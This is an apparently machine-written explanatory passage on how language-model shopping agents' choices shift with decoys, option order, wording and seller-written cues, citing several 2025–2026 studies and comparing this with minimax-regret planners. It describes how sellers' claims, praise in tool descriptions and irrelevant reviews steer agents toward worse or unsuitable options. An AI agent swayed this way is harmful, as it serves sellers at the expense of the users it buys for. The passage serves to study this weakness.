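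Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that choices were unstable only when the two investments were nearly tied. Even a shift of 2.7 nats doesn't change the choice if one investment was already 5 nats ahead. The index also partly reflects how strongly a model expresses its preferences. If two models rank the investments identically but one's scores are all ten times the other's, its shifts in nats are also ten times as large. In their estimates, Gemma 4's scores had the largest scale and Llama 3.1 8B's the smallest, so the index probably exaggerates the difference in consistency between them.

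The third investment was worse than both of the others, so it gave no obvious reason to favour either one. Marketers use more targeted decoys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) distinguishes an *attraction* decoy, which is clearly worse than one option but not the other, from a *compromise* decoy, which makes one option look like the middle choice. Both tend to draw people's choices towards the option they are designed to favour. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), Itzhak and colleagues had already found the attraction effect in language models trained to follow instructions. Jev's response to a label similar to B was in the opposite direction, but such a label is not a worse version of B, so the result provides little evidence about attraction decoys.

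Removing an option can also change the odds between those that remain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With four answers, a model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important". Without "not at all important", the figures might be 75 and 15 per cent, which lowers the odds from 12:1 to 5:1. Part of such a shift could be reasonable because the menu can carry information, as with Sen's apples. Here, "not very important" has become the lowest point on the scale and may express a stronger view.

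### Changes of order, wording and cues

Adding an option usually lengthens the list and may move the existing options, so a change in the model's choice could come from the list's length or order rather than from the new option itself. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem when a language model judges written answers. The experimenter replaces a third answer, C, with a new one, D, and checks whether the ranking of A and B reverses. The list stays the same length, and A and B keep their positions.

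Most experiments on AI shoppers do not vary the set of options. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents based on 17 models choose between two products in an online shop, in over 80,000 trials. Viewing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing it by 89 percentage points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35. When the products had the same rating, a lower price raised Llama 4 Maverick's chance of choosing a product by 93 points. Among 30 people who chose between the same products, the effects of order, rating and price were all below 10 points and not statistically significant.

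However, a consistent agent can also show a large effect. An agent that always buys the cheaper of two equally rated products responds to price as strongly as possible and still satisfies every condition on menus. A strong effect of order is harder to defend, because the order gives no information about the products unless the shop has ranked them.

One of the sentences in the experiment mentioned that a newer version of the product was available, and this made agents less likely to choose the product. The sentence refers to another option without adding it to the menu. But it also suggests that the product is out of date, so the result doesn't show whether the newer version would have worked as a decoy.

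Buyers' circumstances can also shift the choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of for a practical purpose. Some of this effect is sensible, since a shopper who wants a treat may prefer the better product. Paying by gift card instead of from a checking account had a smaller effect, but one that is harder to justify because the buyer could keep any unspent balance either way. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced these effects.

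Irrelevant text in a prompt can lead a model to choose a product it should reject. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), one product was best under a stated rule, but adding reviews of features that the rule did not mention more than doubled the probability of choosing the inferior product. Which product the reviews discussed had an effect of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 2 for whether they praised it.

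### What a seller can change

Sellers write their own product descriptions, so they can exploit some of these effects directly. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the extra price at that point for headphones:

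| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The full audit of seven text-writing models took 113,472 trials, but each condition used only six pairs of products, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also depend on the format. Formatting the same product details as structured data raised the value of the 10,000-customer claim for Jev from 2.0 to 10.8 per cent. The figures combine the appeal of the sentence with the model's sensitivity to price, so a model whose choices hardly respond to price will appear very easy to influence.

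*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that praise in a software tool's description could lead agents to choose tools that couldn't do the job, and that a warning in the agent's instructions helped only one of five models.

A platform controls the order in which products are listed. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first product in 56 per cent of trials and Jev in 60 per cent. An experiment can balance this out by showing the products equally often in each position, but a shopper usually sees only one order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) proposes a method called Runoff for models like Jev, whose sensitivity to order grows with the number of options. Runoff narrows the list to a few leading options and then compares them, ignoring order in both steps. It could also remove some weak decoys before the final comparison, but a decoy that survives the first step could still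 affect the result.

None of the shopping studies shows a seller listing an extra product as a decoy. But a seller with access to the same model could search for one cheaply, since Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for their main run of 284,463 calls.

### Why this differs from regret

Language models and minimax regret can both switch from A to B when C is added, but for different reasons. A model like those in Buchanan and Foster's study gives each option i on list S a score uᵢ(S) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. The odds of A against B are then

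P(A | S) / P(B | S) = exp(u_A(S) − u_B(S)).

If u_A and u_B were fixed, adding C would not change these odds, as Luce's version of IIA requires. The odds change because the list is part of the model's input, so the model calculates new scores for A and B when C is added. In Laya, one part of the network combines information from all the options before scoring them. Rajput and colleagues infer something similar about Jev from its answers, but they could not inspect the model.

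Under minimax regret, adding an option leaves the payoffs of A and B unchanged and can affect the choice between them only if it raises the best payoff in some state. That limit doesn't apply to a language model. In Jev, a paraphrase produced the largest shifts, and a news topic with almost no chance of being chosen still changed the odds. A seller could use the payoff table to design a decoy for a regret-based planner, but would have to find one for a language model by trial and error.

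The remedies also differ. A fixed reference set stabilises regret, but a language model may still change its scores for A and B when the list changes. Scoring each option separately prevents this, but regret still depends on which options are included. A planner that uses a language model to estimate payoffs from a list and then minimises regret would need both remedies.

Using expected utility does not prevent option-set dependence if the payoff estimates depend on which options are listed. In the earlier table, the average payoff at equal odds is 5 for A and 4.5 for B. Suppose a model, after reading C, lowers its estimate for A in state 1 from 10 to 8. A's average falls to 4, and the planner switches to B. A developer can find the cause by comparing the estimated payoffs with and without C. If the rows for A and B differ, the language model's estimates are at least part of the cause. If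 the rows are identical and the choice still changes, the cause is the decision rule.
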